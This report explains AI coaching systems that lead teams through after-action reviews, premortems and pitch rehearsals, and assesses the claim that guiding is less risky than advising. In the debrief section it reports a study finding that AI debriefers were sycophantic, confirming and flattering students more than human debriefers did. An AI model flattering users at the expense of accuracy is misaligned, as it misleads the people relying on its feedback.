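# AI coaching that guides a person through a process and leaves the decisions to them

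## What an AI coach does, and how it differs from an adviser or an autonomous system

An AI coach is software that leads a person through a process, mainly by asking questions, while the person supplies the content and makes the decisions. Most of the recent ones run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to carry on a conversation, plus about a page of instructions on which steps to follow. People use them, for instance, to review a finished project or rehearse a pitch to investors.

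AI advisers and autonomous systems work on the same problems as AI coaches. An adviser recommends an answer or a course of action, which the person may accept or reject. An autonomous system decides or acts without a person approving each case.

Suppose a company's product launch slips by six weeks, and the team wants to do better next time. An AI coach first asks what date the team had planned for and what had to be ready by then. It then asks what happened instead, when someone first suspected the launch would be late, and what that person did about it. The team might work out for itself that the security review began only after the code was finished, and the team then decides what to change.

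An AI adviser reads the schedule, the meeting notes and the bug list, concludes that the security review started four weeks too late, and recommends booking it at the design stage next time. The team can accept or reject this advice.

An autonomous system with access to the company's planning software moves the security review forward in the schedule for the next release and reassigns two engineers to it. The engineers first learn of the change from their calendar invitations.

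| | AI coach | AI adviser | Autonomous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the facts? | The team | Mostly the AI, from the team's records | The AI, from the company's systems |
| Who frames the options? | The team, within the questions the AI asks | The AI | The AI |
| Who chooses? | The team | The team, by accepting or rejecting | The AI |
| Who acts? | The team | The team | The AI |
| What happens when the AI is wrong? | A bad question wastes time or sends the team after the wrong part of the story | A wrong diagnosis takes effect if the team accepts it | The wrong people have new assignments before anyone notices |

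Advocates of coaching base much of their claim that it is lower-risk on the bottom row. The row on framing is less clear-cut, because a question can contain options. In *Analyzing Human Heuristics and Strategies in Everyday Decision-Making Conversations*, Kang, Jeon and colleagues (2026) studied 955 Korean conversations about food and travel. They counted open-ended questions ("What do you feel like eating?") separately from suggestions that narrowed the field ("How about pizza or pasta?"), which made up almost half of all suggestions. "What held you up?" and "Was it the supplier or the testing?" differ in the same way. An AI that asks only the second kind of question is doing a good part of an adviser's job, even if its makers call it a coach.

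The same language model can act as a coach or an adviser, depending on its instructions. Without specific instructions, it will usually advise, as most conversational systems still work mainly as answer providers, according to Kang and colleagues.

### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

People often describe coaching systems as keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must contribute or approve something before a result takes effect. Contributing and approving are different jobs, and treating them as the same causes much confusion.

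When engineers say that a human is in the loop, they usually mean that the human approves what the machine does. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes a human-in-the-loop control system as one that takes no action until a human approves it. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person follows status updates and gives guidance. With the human *out* of the loop, it acts independently after some initial guidance at most. If a manager had to press a button before the scheduling system above could send out the new calendar, the system would belong to the first group. It would no longer be autonomous in the sense defined here, but would be an adviser that can carry out its own advice. The system would still work out the whole schedule, and the manager would only approve it.

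In a coaching session, the person produces the content and the machine runs the process. If the team types nothing, there is no review to approve. In *Assigning AI* (2023), a guide to classroom uses of AI, Ethan and Lilach Mollick of the Wharton School urge students to remain the "human in the loop". Their use of the phrase covers both reviewing and producing content, since they want students to check the AI's output against reliable sources and also to add insights of their own.

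Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, think the popular label "human-in-the-loop" is often wrong. They reserve it for systems where the AI makes the decision and people correct it, such as a video recommender that takes feedback on inappropriate content. They use "AI-in-the-loop" for systems where the person decides and the AI supports them. In their example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury. The AI suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes, and the physician either changes the prescription or explains that relieving acute pain comes first. The physician could still treat the patient without the AI. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies the same division to software agents, with the human as supervisor or validator in one arrangement and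 primary decision-maker in the other.

This is a useful correction, but it does not distinguish coaching from advising. The supporting AI that Natarajan and colleagues describe presents a person with possible actions and their likely consequences. In one of their cases, the AI generates candidate treatment plans and a physician picks one. That AI is acting as an adviser, whereas a coach leaves the person to come up with the options as well as choose among them.

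### Reflective and clarifying questions

Advisers also ask questions, so asking questions does not by itself distinguish a coach. A clarifying question gets information the AI needs before it answers, while a reflective question makes the person think further about their own answer.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on clarifying questions. In one scenario, a person needs a smart lock fitted within a week. The assistant asks whether they would rather install it themselves or have someone do it, gives a benefit and a drawback of each, and then makes a recommendation based on the reply. The paper explicitly distinguishes such questions, which ask for a user's preferences before the assistant answers, from questions that prompt the user's own reasoning.

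For the late launch, "Should I count the two-week holiday shutdown as part of the delay?" is a clarifying question. "You say the review started late. Who knew that in January, and what stopped them from raising it?" is a reflective one. Wording alone often doesn't show which kind a question is, since "What date had you planned for?" could open an advising or a coaching session. The difference is in how the reply is used. An adviser uses it to build a recommendation, while the purpose of a coaching session is to draw out the reply and the thinking behind it.

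An AI coach has to ask some clarifying questions. For example, it needs to know that a supplier was involved before it can ask sensible questions about the supplier. But a system that interviews someone for twenty minutes and then tells them what to do is still an adviser, even if the interview felt like coaching.

### Where the approach comes from

The idea is much older than language models. Edgar Schein, a psychologist at MIT, wrote a book on what he called process consultation in 1969 and later restated the case in *A General Philosophy of Helping*, in the MIT Sloan Management Review. In 1965, he had begun attending the weekly meetings of a young technology company's top managers to help them work better as a team. They shouted and interrupted one another, and when Schein pointed this out, they thanked him but carried on as before. He made more progress once he stopped applying his own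 idea of a good meeting and paid attention to what the group was trying to do, which was to make hard choices about technology and products. He restated ideas that had been cut off or wrote them on the flipchart, and he asked managers who clashed to elaborate.

Schein contrasted process consultation with two other ways of helping. An expert supplies information, which works if the client has identified the real problem, described it correctly and considered the consequences of asking, and if the expert has the information. A "doctor" diagnoses the trouble and prescribes a cure, which works only if, among other things, the client reveals what the diagnosis requires and accepts the treatment. An AI adviser takes on both roles and relies on the same assumptions. A process consultant assumes that clients often do not know what is wrong, and that only they know which remedy will suit their organisation.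 In Schein's summary, "the helper is steering the process, but not adding new content", and the client still owns the problem.

His first guideline was to start in the process role, but his second was not to withhold expertise from a client who really needs it, especially one about to make an error. Even then he preferred to put ideas as questions, along the lines of "Have you thought about options A or B?", and he considered the difference between this and giving advice philosophically crucial. That claim is harder to accept, because although the question may keep the client thinking, the helper has still chosen A and B.

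Professional coaches have drawn a similar distinction. They call their method non-directive, meaning that the coach does not tell the client what to do. The International Coaching Federation, in *What is Coaching?*, defines coaching as a partnership with the client in a "thought-provoking and creative process" meant to help them achieve as much as they can at work and in private life. This definition is broad, but the federation's leaflet *Start the Conversation* (2021) distinguishes coaching from consulting and psychotherapy, which rely on the professional's expertise. In coaching, according to the leaflet, the client is the expert and takes full responsibility for their own decisions and actions. Marcia Reynolds, in *Coach the Person Not the Problem*, adds that coaches do not act as experts even when they have the relevant experience.

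The federation has since tried to turn this into requirements for software. Its *Artificial Intelligence Coaching Framework and Standards* (2024) has a basic and an advanced grade, and providers may certify their own products. At the basic grade, the system should be "mostly non-directive" and help clients generate alternative solutions themselves, although it must also offer some directive interactions. The advanced grade, by contrast, calls for software that suggests personalised alternative goals, estimates the client's chances of reaching a goal, and analyses the probable long-term effects of a chosen solution. By the definitions above, a product that meets all these requirements is an adviser for a fair part of the session, so buyers can't assume that a product labelled "AI coach" won't give advice.

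Non-directive coaching also assumes that the problem has no objectively correct answer. *Can AI Chatbots Provide Coaching in Engineering?* (Qadir, Attique and colleagues, 2026) finds this assumption in the Co-Active school of coaching, which sees the coach's job as helping people align their choices with their values. Engineering students face problems of that kind, but they also face problems with right answers, and for those the researchers think a coach must sometimes just give technical guidance. The slipped launch involves both kinds of problem. There is a factual answer to whether the product would have passed its load test in March, but not to whether the team should have shipped on time with fewer features.

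### The coach among seven classroom roles

Mollick and Mollick describe the coach as one of seven roles that a teacher can assign to a language model, each with its own benefit and risk. Several of the risks involve confabulation, in which the model produces false but plausible statements.

| Role | What the AI does | Main risk, according to Mollick and Mollick |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor | Gives feedback on a student's work | The student accepts mistaken feedback uncritically |
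| Tutor | Teaches a subject directly | Uneven knowledge and serious confabulation |
| Coach | Prompts students to examine their own thinking | A tone that does not suit the student; incorrect advice |
| Teammate | Offers other viewpoints and helps a team work together | Confabulation; clashes of "personality" |
| Student | Receives explanations and corrections from the learner | Confabulation or arguing back spoils the exercise |
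| Simulator | Sets up a scenario for practice | A scenario with the wrong degree of realism |
| Tool | Carries out tasks | The student hands over the thinking as well as the work |

The coach's job in this scheme is to prompt metacognition, which means noticing and managing one's own thinking. It asks students to look back on a team project, or to imagine that a coming one has failed and explain why. The tutor is the most similar role, because the Mollicks also instruct it to hold back solutions and ask leading questions. But a tutor's questions lead toward an answer already in the textbook. When a coach asks why a particular launch was late, there is no answer key, and the people who were there have more information about it than the model does.

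This report uses "AI coach" more broadly than the Mollicks do in their table. A pitch rehearsal would fall under their simulator role, since the AI plays the investor, with some of the mentor's feedback at the end. Here it counts as coaching as long as the founder writes the pitch and decides what to change. The Mollicks' coach can also act temporarily as an adviser, because they encourage students to share their challenges with it and "ask directly for advice". They describe all seven of their approaches as largely untested.

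### Where a coach sits on a scale of autonomy

Researchers have ranked machines by how independently they act for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. For current AI agents, ARC adopts five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) and pairs higher levels with stricter controls.

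Feng and colleagues name each of their five levels of agent autonomy after the user's role, and illustrate them all with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the research and calls on the agent for a summary or a search. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. At level 3 the agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user, a *consultant*, for preferences and expertise. At level 4 the agent contacts the user, an *approver*, only when it hits an obstacle or needs permission for a consequential step. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The model, tools and working environment stay the same across the levels, and only the agent's design changes.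 Feng and colleagues therefore conclude that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability.

The upper levels make the earlier distinctions more precise. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, which is a clarifying question because the agent then writes the report. A level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it, so the human is in the loop only to approve. The paper raises the concern that disengaged users will approve whatever the agent proposes without checking it.

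Two products with "consultant-level" autonomy could work in nearly opposite ways, because scales of AI autonomy differ on who the consultant is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of these scales, includes one in which the AI is the consultant and takes a substantive role only when a human invokes it. In the scale by Feng and colleagues, the user is the consultant and the agent does most of the work.

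An AI coach fits best at level 1, where the user keeps the planning and the agent avoids making choices that depend on the user's preferences. The fit is imperfect because a level 1 agent mostly follows the user and offers help, whereas a coach sets the order of the conversation and decides what to ask next. The coach has little control over the content but quite a lot over the process, and a scale that measures how far a system works without its user has no separate place for that combination. The scale separates autonomous systems from the rest well enough, but it can put a coach at the same level as an adviser that speaks only when consulted.

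## How an after-action review, a premortem and a pitch rehearsal are run by an AI

An AI coach runs the process mostly according to its prompt, the written instructions that the language model receives before the conversation starts. Some designers publish their prompts, so anyone can check what they tell the AI to do and where they let it give its own opinion. The prompts described here come from the Wharton School and cover an after-action review, a premortem and a practice pitch to investors.

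### Where the after-action review came from

In an after-action review, a team discusses what was supposed to happen, what happened, why the two differed and what it learned. The US Army developed the method in the 1970s for units that had just finished a training exercise. It has since spread to companies and to hospitals, where people usually call it a debrief. Todd Henshaw, a former director of military leadership at West Point, recommends that managers use it to review successes and failures systematically.

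Reviews of this kind improve performance on average, at least when people run them. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled 46 samples with 2,136 participants in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013). Participants who held a debrief outperformed control groups by 0.67 standard deviations, which means the average participant with a debrief did better than roughly three-quarters of those without one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review* (2021), by Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur, found a somewhat larger effect, 0.79 standard deviations, across 61 studies.

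Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also found signs that debriefs work better with a facilitator and a clear structure, and an AI coach could provide both. But these analyses predate chatbots that could lead such a discussion, so an AI-led review may not have effects of the same size.

### The after-action review prompt

In *Prompt*, a collection of classroom exercises, Mollick and Mollick have the AI act as a helpful and curious team coach. It begins by introducing itself, explaining what an after-action review is for and asking the team to describe its project in detail. It may also announce the review's four questions in advance. One person types, but the AI tells the team that everyone should contribute, because any one person's view is narrow.

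After each question, the AI must wait. The Mollicks write "Do not move on until the team responds" more than once, and they add "Do not play the role of the team". A language model produces text that plausibly comes next, and an answer plausibly follows a question. Without these instructions, the AI might ask why the launch was late and then explain the reasons itself.

Once the AI understands the project, it asks what the goal was, and then what happened and why. It encourages team members to give as many reasons as possible and to test their assumptions. The prompt also contains notes in square brackets that the AI must not show to students. Under these notes, if a reply is one line long or lacks nuance, the AI should ask for the reasoning behind it, invite other members to comment and find out whether anyone disagrees. The AI then asks what the team would do differently and what it would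 keep doing. It should again probe short answers, and also ask about successes, since these may have been luck.

The AI judges the team's answers throughout, even though it doesn't share its opinions. It has to decide which answers are short or lack nuance, and a team that gives a brief but correct answer may have to defend it through several more questions.

The AI then fills in a two-by-two chart with a box for each of the four questions. The team has discussed most of this by now, but the AI isn't required to ask "What did you learn?" after announcing the question at the start, so it may have to infer that answer from what the team would change or keep. Mollick and Mollick also don't restrict the chart to things the team said.

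In the last step, the AI writes a takeaway document that includes the chart and "your thoughts and advice as a coach". The document should discuss the team's challenges and how to use the lessons next time, and end with steps the team and its members can take to improve. The AI is now advising rather than coaching, but the team has already worked out its own account and can compare the advice with it. Because the team keeps the document, the AI's advice may outlast much of what the members said to one another.

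### An invented session about the late launch

In the following invented session, the AI follows the after-action prompt. The team had planned to launch its product on 2 March but launched on 13 April. The product manager types for everyone.

When the AI asks what happened and why, she writes, "The security review took too long." Because the answer is so short, the AI asks, "Does everyone on the team see it that way?" An engineer disagrees, saying that the review took three weeks, as it always does, but started only when the code was finished. A tester adds that she had seen the delay coming in January. The AI asks her, "What stopped you from raising it then?" She replies that the weekly meeting covered only new features, and the engineer says that nobody was in charge of the review anyway.

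So far the AI has contributed no ideas about security reviews, but its next question could easily introduce one. "Would it have helped to book the review at the design stage?" is a polite, single question, but it contains the same recommendation an AI adviser would have made after reading the schedule. If the AI instead asks "What would you do differently?", as the prompt requires, the team might come up with something else, such as putting the review on the weekly meeting agenda.

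Suppose the team does suggest that, and the AI moves on to the chart. Under "Why was there a difference?" it writes, "No one owned the security review." The engineer gave this reason, but the tester gave a different one, and by leaving hers out the AI has chosen the cause. The product manager may not notice, because the sentence looks like a summary. To stay in the coach's role, the AI could write down both reasons or ask the team which one mattered more.

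The takeaway document then recommends appointing a security lead for every release, which nobody on the team had proposed. Here the AI is following its prompt, which tells it to give advice.

### The premortem prompt

A premortem is a planning exercise in which people imagine that their project has failed and list the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in a 2007 article. Mollick and Mollick write in their premortem prompt that people are often reluctant to voice doubts while planning, or are too invested in the project to foresee problems, and that imagining failure makes it safe to speak up.

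The AI first asks the students to describe the project briefly and say what success and failure would mean. It then asks them to imagine that the project has failed and to write down every reason they can think of. The AI must not describe the failure, suggest how or why it happened, or assume how severe it was. If the AI began with "Imagine that your main supplier has gone bankrupt", the students would probably spend much of the session on suppliers.

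Next, the students judge how likely and how severe each risk is. The AI suggests concentrating on risks that are both likely and serious, and asks how the students could strengthen their plan. If they ask it for an answer, it tells them to think again and gives a hint as a question. At the end, it produces a chart of the plan, possible failures and ways to avoid them, which must contain "only the student responses", so the students take away no written advice from the AI.

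This design is much stricter than the after-action review, but the AI still has some influence over the content. A hint such as "What would happen if a supplier were late?" names a risk that the students had not thought of. The AI also judges whether their ideas for avoiding failure are plausible, and keeps questioning any it finds implausible.

The Mollicks have revised the prompt since their 2023 guide to classroom AI. The new version is more thorough because it also has the AI ask what failure would mean and how likely and severe each risk is. They originally told the AI only to keep questioning students whose ideas made no sense, but now they also tell it to help them "co develop mitigation strategies". If the AI helps develop the strategies, it is hard to see how the final chart can contain only the students' responses.

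### PitchQuest, a rehearsal with several AIs

PitchQuest is a prototype simulator in which students practise pitching a business idea to a venture capitalist. *AI Agents and Education* (Mollick, Mollick and colleagues, 2024) describes how the simulator splits the work among several AI agents, meaning separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-4, each with its own goal and instructions. A student fills in a survey, watches a video about pitching, talks to a mentor, chooses an investor and pitches either their own idea or a ready-made one. Afterwards, the student receives feedback and a document of further tips.

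| Agent | Who receives its output | What it does | Does it guide or judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor | Student | Answers questions about pitching and helps the student prepare | Guides, with some teaching |
| Investor | Student | Listens to the pitch and asks about whatever is missing | Guides openly and grades in secret |
| Evaluator | Student | Reads the transcript and gives feedback and advice | Judges and advises |
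| Progress agent | Instructor | Names one strength and one weakness for each student | Judges |
| Class insights agent | Instructor | Looks for patterns across the whole class | Judges and advises |

The mentor asks open-ended questions and offers hints and examples. If a student wants it to write the pitch, it must decline and give guidance instead. After three questions, it sends the student to the investor.

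All three investors are friendly, because the designers expected many students to be new to pitching. Their interests differ. "Anna Ito", for example, likes technical detail and presses founders on whether their product can scale. But all three want to hear the same six things: the target audience, the need, the product's name, its category, its key benefit and its advantage over competitors. The investor tries to draw out any missing items through questions instead of giving the student the list.

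With every reply, the AI investor also writes notes that the student never sees, with a grade for the pitch so far, feedback and a plan for the next question. Mollick and colleagues give the example of a student pitching DragoRealm AR, an app that lets people raise virtual dragons and see them fly around their surroundings. The investor calls the concept fascinating and asks who the target audience is and what need the app meets. In the hidden notes, it grades the pitch a C and calls it vivid but vague about its audience and how the app differs from its rivals.

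The notes help keep the conversation on course, and they probably add realism, since real investors can also be friendly about ideas they don't intend to fund. But they also show how much the investor can be judging while asking a friendly question. The designers advise students not to take the investor's view of whether their idea is good too seriously.

The evaluator gives its verdict more openly, telling the student what worked and what to improve. Its grade determines which of two recorded videos the student sees next. In one, a human expert congratulates the student, and in the other, the expert says more practice may be necessary.

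The progress agent writes two sentences about each student for the instructor. It can also suggest whom to call on in class, such as a student who told a good story about their product. The class insights agent reads these summaries instead of the conversations, because GPT-4 could not take in every transcript at once. A mistake by the progress agent can therefore reappear in the report on the class, though the instructor can check the full transcripts.

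Mollick and colleagues were still evaluating how well the design teaches when they published it. They call for controlled trials with people and for comparisons between AI simulators and other ways of teaching. They also recommend testing each agent by trying to provoke harmful or biased output, repeating the same exercise to see whether the agent behaves consistently, and seeing what happens if a student argues or refuses to answer. Testers should also check that the agent follows its steps, suits both weak and strong students, and passes information correctly to the other agents.

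The designers had already found in their own experiments that the AI was good at playing out pitches and negotiations but had trouble with difficult conversations, conflict and ethical dilemmas. A review of a failed project can easily involve all three.

### Known faults in following the process

In their 2023 guide, Mollick and Mollick report that their coach sometimes asks several questions at once, despite being told to ask one. It can keep returning to one aspect of the team's experience or lose track of the next step. It may also mirror the user's tone, so that a curt or anxious student gets curt or anxious replies.

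GPT-4 was then the only model that carried out their prompts consistently. Their main remedy was to put students in charge. Students could start again, try a different model or tell the AI to move on, ideally in a classroom where an instructor could remind them what the exercise was for.

PitchQuest relies less on the user to notice problems. Ordinary program code checks that each of the investor's replies contains all the required parts, and requests a new one if any are missing. After nine messages from the student, the program tells the investor to start wrapping up. A limit of twelve responses keeps a loop from continuing indefinitely, though one could still waste much of the session.

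It is unclear how often newer models show these faults, because there seems to be no published test of the leading 2026 models that counts loops, lost steps or doubled questions in exercises like these. In *Prompt Library*, Mollick and Mollick still warn that a prompt can work differently in another model, or in the same model at a later date, and they recommend checking whether it stays on track in long conversations. Today's models follow long instructions much better than GPT-4 did, so loops and lost steps are probably much rarer. There is less reason to expect mirrored tone to be rarer, because a model can follow every step and still answer a curt team curtly.

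A better model also can't fix faulty instructions. The after-action prompt tells the AI to ask what happened and why in a single step, and later to ask what the team would do differently and what it would keep doing, again in a single step. A model that follows the prompt perfectly will ask two questions at once, and the team may answer only the easier one.

### Studies of AI-led debriefs

The most direct comparison of debriefs with a chatbot and with a person is a German study, *Debriefing in Virtual Reality Simulations for the Development of Counseling Competences* (Evangelou, Mulders and Träg, 2026). Using virtual reality headsets, 45 education students counselled "Lena", a fictional client who was thinking of changing careers and was played by a research assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned 22 students to a debrief with a chatbot and 23 to one with a person. In both groups,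 the students first described their immediate reactions, then analysed which communication techniques they had used and how well these had worked, and finally summed up what they had learned. Sessions averaged about fourteen and a half minutes in both groups.

After the debrief, the students rated their own counselling competence 0.35 points higher on an eight-point scale than they had just before it. Their confidence as counsellors also rose slightly. Evangelou and colleagues found no significant difference in these gains between the chatbot-led and human-led debriefs. But the students preferred the human-led debriefs, rating them 4.4 out of 5 on average and the chatbot's 3.9, a large difference of 1.1 standard deviations.

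The researchers conclude that a chatbot could be a feasible alternative where trained facilitators are scarce. That is reasonable, but the study does not show that the chatbot and trained facilitators are equally good. With groups this small, it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the researchers measured only what students thought of their own skills. Every group had a debrief, so some of the gain may have come from having 15 minutes to think. On the other hand, the chatbot ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, and a current model might well do better.

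The conversations differed more than the competence ratings did. According to Evangelou and colleagues, students gave fuller and more evaluative reflections to the human debriefers, who adapted their questions to the students' answers. The chatbot ran more structured sessions and tended to confirm what the student said.

In *Too Positive to Be True?*, Träg, Mulders and Evangelou (2026) used software to classify 958 statements by AI and human debriefers as positive or negative. The AI's statements were significantly more positive, and far fewer were negative. The researchers take this as evidence of sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The debriefer's tone did not predict how competent the students felt afterwards. Still, a coach this positive would be a poor choice for reviewing the late launch, where the useful moment came when somebody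 questioned the claim that the security review had taken too long.

Healthcare has used debriefs for years, but there is little research on AI-led ones there either. Alnazawi and Almarhabi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to support debriefing in simulation-based healthcare education*, found only seven published studies on any use of AI in debriefing, most of them small, and little objective evidence that it improved learners' performance. In only one of the seven studies, an AI led learners through the reflection. The 52 nursing students in that study talked to the AI after a virtual simulation, and the time they spent talking to it had no significant correlation with their grades.

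Most of the other studies used AI to help or analyse human debriefers. In one, which used software to measure talking time, fifteen novice instructors talked 56% of the time during the debriefs they led. Human facilitators evidently also drift from asking into telling, so it would be unfair to judge an AI coach against an ideal facilitator who never does.

### Tools that write the review for the team

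Many debriefing products don't lead a conversation. In *AI integration in healthcare simulation debriefing*, Stocks, Place and colleagues (2026) distinguish chatbots that talk to learners from tools that analyse a recording or transcript and give the human facilitator a summary, a list of topics or suggested questions. Facilitators who tried such tools liked the structure, but some noticed that the output did not match what they had seen. Other systems score performance, for example by tracking how a trainee surgeon moves the instruments, and some combine several of these techniques. Stocks and colleagues want the facilitator or the learners to make the final decision about what to use from the written summaries.

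AI summaries of after-action reviews need checking. In *Generative AI in simulation debriefings* (2026), Tscholl, Ebensperger and colleagues had AI write 26 reports on teamwork from transcripts of medical simulations. Experts valued the transcripts and the illustrative quotations. But the reports sometimes attributed statements to the wrong speaker, generalised too broadly and missed anything non-verbal, and local dialects may have added errors to the transcripts. In a review of who warned whom about a delay, crediting the warning to the wrong person could do real damage.

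*LogiDebrief* (2025) describes a system that reviews emergency calls by filling in a quality form on how the call-taker handled them. It combines a language model with explicit logical rules. For comparison, the researchers also tested language models without such rules, and these scored below 40% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed items and false alarms and reaches 100% when there are none. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. But emergency calls are well suited to automatic review, because the call-taker has a manual to follow and the recording captures nearly everything that matters.

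Some vendors use the name "after-action review" for this kind of assessment. Conducttr's *Bring your Own Prompt (BYOP)*, a help page for its simulation software, explains how customers can write prompts that "assess player responses against your organisation's standards". A buyer who expects the Army's four questions may instead get a tool that grades players' responses.

A tool of this sort would read the schedule and meeting notes from the late launch and produce a finished account in minutes, while a discussion would take an hour. The account would omit that the tester had seen the delay coming in January, because she never raised it and nobody wrote it down.

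## The case that guiding is the lower-risk design

Mollick and Mollick write in their 2023 classroom guide that confabulation risks "are not as severe in coaching", because coaching exercises are meant to get students thinking. They consider the risk highest when the AI is a tutor, which has to state facts about its subject, and lowest when it plays a student and the learner does the explaining, so a coach falls somewhere in between. They add that language models make things up most often when asked for quotations, sources or other details, which a coach seldom needs to supply.

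This argument is plausible, but it rests on the design of the exercise. The Mollicks did not compare the number of errors in coaching and tutoring sessions. In the same passage, they concede that coaching brings new risks. The AI may lose its place, mirror a student's tone, refuse to work with the student, or give bad advice. Most of these faults waste time and frustrate the student. Bad advice is more serious, because a student who follows it is no better off than if an adviser had given it.

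### A formula for AI-caused harm

When advocates call coaching lower-risk, they mostly mean that a coach does less damage through its own errors. For a single decision, the expected damage is:

**AI-caused harm = chance that the AI introduces an error × chance that the person acts on it × cost of the wrong choice**

The second chance applies only to people who have received an error. It should also leave out anyone who would have made the same wrong choice without the AI, because the AI did not cause their mistake.

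Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people each face a decision where a wrong choice costs $1,000. An adviser gives 20 of them a bad recommendation and half of those follow it, so 10 people lose a total of $10,000. A coach gives only 4 of them a false idea and half of those act on it, so 2 people lose a total of $2,000.

In this example, the coach does better only because it introduces fewer errors. If its errors were harder to spot and all 4 people acted on them, the harm would double to $4,000, and the coach would still do better, but by less. The formula also leaves out the wrong choices people make on their own, which are the starting point of the case for direct advice.

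Why expect a coach's numbers to be lower? The argument combines five claims, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

### The AI asserts less, so less can be false

An AI that asks "What date had you planned for?" makes no claim that could be false. The more of a session it spends asking such questions, the fewer chances it has to introduce an error.

Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, tested an assistant that takes this idea close to its limit. Participants had to choose between two options, revealing information about them one piece at a time. They could write notes on whatever seemed important and ask the assistant, SERA, for a summary. SERA was instructed to restate the notes briefly and impartially. It then asked participants about their priorities or what they still needed to know.

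In two experiments with 54 people each, participants chose more accurately and felt more confident with SERA than without it, especially when the information arrived in a less predictable pattern. The experiments compared SERA with no feedback, so they don't show that it works better than an adviser. But they do suggest that an AI can improve decisions while adding almost no facts of its own.

Most AI coaches make more claims than SERA does. The Mollicks' 2023 premortem prompt tells the AI to look up two researchers and explain why premortems are important, and a model without web access could easily invent a finding. Their prompt for reflecting on teamwork has the AI tell students when their answers show growth, which is a judgment that may be wrong.

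Questions can also include false assumptions. If an AI coach asks a founder, "How will you get the export licence?" when she doesn't need one, she may spend a month trying to get it.

Coaching conversations are long, so the claim holds only if the coach also asserts less over the whole session. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of a coach's questions independently has a 1% chance of containing a false premise. Over 20 questions, the chance of at least one false premise is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. An adviser that gives one recommendation and is wrong 10% of the time would introduce errors less often.

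### The person knows the situation and filters out errors

The Mollicks remind students that the AI "doesn't know you or your context". The team in the late-launch example knows that the security review took its usual three weeks, so it can correct an AI that assumes the review ran long.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same problem using the term "unobservables", taken from earlier research. These are facts that affect a decision but that the AI wasn't built to consider, such as a complicated family background in a social work case or a patient's preferences. An AI adviser can make a confident recommendation without these facts, whereas a coach at least gives the person a chance to mention them.

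Whether a person reasons before or after seeing the AI's suggestion may also matter. Reicherts and colleagues distinguish reasoning *forward* through a problem toward one's own solution from reasoning *backward* from a solution the AI has proposed. Someone who starts from the AI's recommendation has to reconstruct the reasons for it and may look only for reasons to agree, whereas working out her own view first gives her something to compare it with.

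This works only if the error concerns something the person knows about. The founder can reject a false statement about her customers, but she may not know whether her product needs an export licence, which could be why she was talking to an AI. She must also notice the error, and how often people do that is an empirical question.

The argument from missing context is weaker than it used to be. A current model can read a company's schedules, messages and meeting notes, which contain some of what Reicherts and colleagues call unobservable. It still can't read what nobody wrote down, such as the tester's worry in January.

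### Nothing takes effect until the person acts

If an AI coach misunderstands why a team's launch was late, the team's calendar stays the same until somebody changes it. Before then, the team can think the decision over, ask a colleague or come across new evidence. Each of these lowers the chance that anyone acts on the error.

This is a strong reason to prefer a coach to an autonomous system, but a weak reason to prefer one to an adviser, because an adviser's recommendation also has no effect until someone accepts it. The argument for a coach over an adviser has to rest on the other claims.

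The pause also helps only if people use it to reconsider. A founder who rehearses her pitch at nine and meets the investor at ten has little time to do so. The coach must also be unable to act, which product designers can no longer take for granted. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says ChatGPT will guide people through personal challenges without deciding for them. The same post advertises ChatGPT Agent, which can book a doctor's appointment or plan a birthday party. A coach built into such a product needs its permissions switched off for the session, or at least needs to ask before using them.

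Some harm happens before the person makes any decision. A written summary that blames the wrong colleague does damage as soon as other people read it.

### Responsibility stays with someone who can answer for it

The Mollicks tell students that they are responsible for their own work, including any facts the AI gives them. A manager who chose a new date for the security review can likewise explain her reasons to her director, hear objections and change her mind. An AI model can produce an explanation too, but nobody can demote it or hold it liable for the delay. A company can sometimes hold the vendor liable, though vendors rarely know enough about a particular launch to explain why the date was wrong.

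In the formula, responsibility reduces harm only indirectly. It may lower the middle term by making people check more carefully before they act. It may also lower the cost if the person in charge notices that something has gone wrong and fixes it. If neither happens, making someone responsible leaves the harm unchanged.

The person must therefore have the authority to choose differently, and enough time and information to do so. An employee whose boss expects her to carry out whatever ends up in the coach's chart lacks the freedom that would make her responsible in a useful sense. Critics of human oversight think this is common.

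### The person keeps practising judgment

Reicherts and colleagues list deskilling, the loss of ability through lack of practice, among the known problems with AI that recommends answers. Advocates of coaching expect their design to avoid it, because the person still has to describe the problem, think of options and choose. If they are right, people should become less likely to act on the AI's errors over time. For example, a manager who has led her team through ten reviews should be better at noticing a bad suggestion in the eleventh.

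Coaching could also fail to produce this benefit. The person has to do the thinking, and a student who pastes the coach's questions into a second chatbot practises very little. The Mollicks see a "substantial risk" that students will use AI as a crutch. The questions must also be hard enough to require judgment. Even then, people may be unable to think of good questions themselves if the coach always supplies them. Someone who has only run premortems with an AI may not think to run one without it. Learning trials can test whether the skill carries over, but people who argue for coaching usually assume that it does.

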